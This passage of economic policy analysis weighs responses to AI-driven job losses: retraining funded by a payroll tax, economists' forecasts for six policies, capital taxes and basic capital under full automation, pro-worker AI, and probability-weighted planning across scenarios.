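Karger and colleagues described a retraining programme in enough detail to test. People who lose jobs in industries at high risk of automation get up to $25,000 a year for courses, for up to two years, and up to $5,000 to move for a course. People who still work in those industries can spend half their working hours training at 90 percent of their pay, and employers get half of those wages back as tax credits. Employers and employees split a 0.5 percent payroll tax to cover the cost.

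American wages and salaries come to roughly $13 trillion a year, so the tax would raise about $65 billion. If every trainee used the full $25,000 a year for two years, that would pay for 1.3 million new trainees a year, or fewer once the tax credits are included. The table compares this number with the fall in cognitive employment in Anthropic's three scenarios, assuming about 100 million cognitive workers today.

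| Scenario | Cognitive jobs lost per year to 2030 | Share of those workers the tax could retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.1 million | All |
| Substantial | 1.1 million | All |
| Extreme | 6.1 million | About a fifth |

The programme also needs jobs for people to train for. If AI is superhuman only at narrow tasks, a paralegal whose firm gives contract review to AI could learn to run closings, manage clients or check the AI's work. Pay for that work may rise because AI does it badly, and law firms would have a reason to share the cost of training. The paralegal could also become a nurse or an electrician.

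A general drop-in replacement could run the closings too. Training for another office job would then be pointless, so the remaining options would be physical work, care, and jobs the law reserves for people. In the general case calculated earlier with Anthropic's model, 2.7 times as many people work in non-cognitive jobs and total pay is 16 percent lower. The new electricians would push down the pay of existing ones, and the payroll tax would raise less money just as more people needed training.

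The jobs people retrain for might also disappear. Suppose two years of courses cost $50,000, the trainee gives up a job paying $35,000 a year, and the new occupation pays $25,000 a year more. The training costs $120,000 in total and pays for itself after 4.8 years in the new job. If the chance of losing that job to AI or robots is *q* each year, the job lasts 1 ÷ *q* years on average, so the training is worthwhile only if *q* is below about 21 percent. The job lasts ten years on average if *q* is 10 percent, but only a little over three if *q* is 30 percent, in which case the training loses money.

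Jobs that AI can't yet do may be riskier than they look. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* summarises a model by the MIT researchers Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, in which people produce data as they work and the data improves AI. When tasks depend on each other, work concentrates in the bottleneck tasks. Pay for those tasks holds up for a while, but doing them generates the data that eventually allows AI to automate them. The model assumes that ordinary work produces usable training data. But AI companies also buy specially made data, which suggests that much ordinary work doesn't produce data they can use.

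At a workshop that Partnership on AI held in Washington in July 2026, participants discussing the United States generally favoured training in both a slow and a fast scenario. Those discussing other countries thought training mattered most in the slow one. The figures above support the second view, since retraining works while displacement is moderate and the new jobs last, but it can't be the main response to a general replacement for cognitive labour.

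### What economists expect six policies to do

Karger and colleagues asked respondents to forecast how each of six policies, on its own, would change growth and labour force participation in 2030. The table gives economists' median answers in percentage points, first for their overall forecast and then assuming rapid AI progress. VAT is value-added tax, a tax on goods and services.

| Policy | Funding | Growth | Participation | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
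|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.5% payroll tax | +0.1 / +0.2 | +0.5 / +1.0 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of past pay for 18 months | Higher payroll tax on employers | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Federal spending of 0.4% of GDP a year to speed up AI | 0.7% VAT | +0.3 / +0.2 | 0 / 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 15% VAT | 0 / 0 | −2.0 / −2.0 | 37.4% | 47.9% |
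| Tax on large AI users' electricity | Revenue goes to consumers | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 0.5% VAT | 0 / 0 | +1.0 / +2.0 | 13.7% | 57.1% |

Economists' support for a policy doesn't always match their forecasts of its effects. They expected the job guarantee to raise participation the most, but it was the policy they liked least because many thought the government would create unproductive jobs. Most favoured better unemployment benefits even though they expected them to change neither measure, and some valued the benefits as a way to keep society stable.

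The job guarantee would also run short of money in the scenario where it helps most. Two percentage points of participation is about 5.4 million people, and paying each of them $15 an hour full time would cost $162 billion a year, before any spending on materials or health insurance. Even a 0.5 percent tax on the whole of GDP would raise only about $150 billion.

A basic income at this level would cost about $3 trillion a year, or a tenth of GDP. Economists expected some recipients to stop working, which is a serious drawback when employers need workers but less of one when AI can do most of the work. Some economists also suggested that payments could prevent unrest if AI progressed rapidly.

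The survey doesn't show how many economists would support a basic income in that case, because the question about support didn't specify a scenario. On average they gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, so the 37.4 percent mostly reflects futures in which people still live on wages. Several economists doubted that retraining could keep up with rapid automation, although the median forecast was that retraining would help more in that scenario.

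### From wages to ownership

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) explains why a general system changes the policy problem. In its model, production needs both physical capital, including computers and robots, and cognitive work, which people or AI can do. The paper compares AI that serves as a tool, AI that automates some essential tasks, and AI that automates all of them.

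As long as some essential tasks need people, human work stays scarce and wages keep a stable share of income in the long run. When AI can do every essential task, companies can copy the software onto any suitable machine, so people and software are no longer scarce. Physical capital is still scarce, and its share of income approaches 100 percent.

People own very unequal amounts of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

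In the general case of Anthropic's model, if output starts at 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital, it rises to 244 by 2030, with about 50 going to workers and 194 to owners. A worker who owns no capital is then 16 percent poorer. A 5 percent tax on capital income, paid out to workers, would cover their loss, but there would be a larger dispute over who gets the rest of that income.

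Growiec and colleagues compare several ways to share it.

| Policy | Income inequality under full automation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital: everyone gets a stake in companies | Falls | People must not be able to sell their stakes |
| Capital tax that pays for a basic income | Falls | Owners can move or hide their capital |
| Permits to build computers and robots, with the revenue paid to everyone | Falls | The state has to monitor what firms build |
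| Consumption tax that pays for a basic income | Falls less | Misses output that AI uses for anything other than human consumption |
| Tax on the tokens that AI models process, paid out the same way | No lasting change | Software's share of income shrinks |

In the long run, if the government taxes all capital income at a rate *τ* and pays the revenue out equally, the variance of incomes, measured relative to the average, falls to (1 − *τ*)² of its old value. A 30 percent tax, for example, reduces the variance to 49 percent of its old value.

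The conclusion about token taxes is weak for 2030 because it describes the long run. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that software's share of income could rise sharply before it falls. A few AI companies with unmatched models might keep charging high prices for years, and a token tax would then raise substantial revenue.

Taxing capital could also hurt workers during the transition. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, average pay falls by 9 percent if capital is slow to grow and rises by 30 percent if its supply is unlimited, so a tax meant to replace lost wages could reduce them further if it discouraged investment. Growiec and colleagues cite research by Korinek and Lockwood that favours consumption taxes in this period, because a consumption tax with a constant rate doesn't discourage investment. A government could start with a consumption tax and rely more on capital taxes as wages become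 less important.

Countries that mostly buy AI from abroad have less to tax. In GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario, the profits go largely overseas while British workers lose their jobs. Barhoumi and colleagues expect the loss of tax revenue to be worst in countries that import most of their AI. They recommend taxing individuals' capital income and avoiding blunt taxes on robots.

### Steering AI towards human skills

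Governments could also try to influence which kinds of AI companies build. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. A tool can fail this test by making electricians faster, which can lower the price of their work, or by letting novices do an expert's tasks, which can lower the expert's pay. Of the five types of technology the paper distinguishes, only the one that creates new tasks for people clearly passes.

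Three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics illustrate this. The first guides untrained people through repairs, so airlines no longer need to pay to train mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, which benefits most of them but exposes senior mechanics to more competition from juniors. The third trains mechanics to service spacecraft, a field with growing demand and few existing workers to displace.

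Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be better at helping people with their work than at automating it, because an automated system has to be nearly flawless, while a tool that is sometimes wrong can still help an expert who notices the mistakes. They think companies underinvest in such tools because replacing expertise looks more profitable and because AI developers treat surpassing people as the highest goal. Their nine policy directions include public investment in AI for health care and education, changes to the tax code, stronger competition policy and legal protection for workers' expertise.

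The argument fits a narrow superhuman system well. In the earlier calculation, such a system raises average pay by 23 percent if it mostly helps people, but by only 4 percent if it works alone and no new tasks appear. Steering towards the first case means a smaller rise in output, 29 percent instead of 63 percent.

The argument's main premises would not hold for a general drop-in replacement, which would be reliable enough to work alone and could learn new tasks as well as people could. Governments could then keep people in cognitive jobs only by limiting what firms automate, and the lost output would grow over time.

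The case for spreading ownership is strongest with a general system, but it also applies to a narrow one. If firms let a narrow system work alone on everything it covers, the labour share falls to 38 percent in the same calculation. Growiec and colleagues expect the labour share to recover eventually, but that would come too late to be much help to someone who loses a job in 2029.

### Whether to attach probabilities

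GO-Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios and argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* offers people a concrete future to discuss "rather than an abstract debate about probabilities". But officials must divide one budget between all the scenarios, and without probabilities they may spend too much of it on an unlikely one.

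The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the problem. Costs are in billions of dollars a year and include the harm that each plan fails to prevent.

| Plan | Narrow scenario | General scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining alone | 20 | 500 |
| Retraining, plus a payment system that can expand quickly | 25 | 260 |
| Full basic income from the start | 150 | 200 |

Officials can compare the policies by weighting their costs in each scenario by its probability. If *p* is the chance of the general scenario, retraining alone has the lowest expected cost when *p* is below 2 percent, retraining with the payment system when *p* is between 2 and 68 percent, and the full basic income when *p* is above 68 percent. An official who looks only at the worst case will choose the full basic income even if *p* is 0.1 percent, where retraining alone has the lowest expected cost.

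Relying on probabilities can also leave governments unprepared for unlikely outcomes that matter. An official who puts *p* at 1 percent will choose retraining alone and have nothing else ready if the unlikely case occurs. Similarly, a finance ministry that relies on economists' overall forecast of 5 percent unemployment in 2030 has little reason to plan for the 11.9 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

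It makes sense to use scenarios to find where a policy fails, and then ask only whether that failure is likely enough to justify preparing for it. The middle half of economists gave rapid progress a chance of about 7 to 20 percent. Given the costs in the table, all of them could choose the same plan without agreeing on the probability. However, their estimates are for a scenario that includes capable robots, so they are only a rough guide to the chance of a general replacement for cognitive labour.

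### Policies that do tolerably in every scenario

The 46 participants at Partnership on AI's workshop looked for steps worth taking in 2026 whether AI progressed slowly or fast. Their more popular proposals for the United States included better unemployment insurance, more training through community colleges and apprenticeships, and public services that don't depend on having a job. The table also lists universal basic capital, provided through individual accounts.

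| Policy | Narrow scenario | General scenario | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better unemployment insurance | Supports people between jobs | Replaces lost pay until it runs out | Up to $630 a year per worker in Karger and colleagues' version, and perhaps longer job searches |
| Health cover and pensions without an employer | Makes changing jobs easier | Protects people who can't find one | Permanent spending that payroll taxes may not sustain |
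| Training through existing colleges | Moves people into scarce work | Helps some into physical and care work | Wasted if AI takes the new jobs |
| Capital accounts for everyone | Add a small income | Can become a main source of income | Money up front, with little to pay out by 2030 |

None of these policies would be enough in a scenario where AI can generally replace cognitive labour, and many participants worried that their proposals might not match the disruption in the fast version of that scenario. Larger payments could wait until they were needed. Some groups wanted triggers that would expand support automatically, but others replied that governments have historically created such policies only after a crisis.

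Anthropic has proposed policies in three stages, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. Capital accounts and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a new job pays less, would start now. Unemployment insurance would expand if unemployment reached recession levels. Payments like a basic income, and new taxes to fund them, would follow only if unemployment rose beyond anything on record.

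A policy triggered by the unemployment rate could start too late, because the rate excludes people who have given up looking for work. The share of working-age people with a job would be a better trigger, because it takes these people into account and doesn't fall just because more people reach retirement age.
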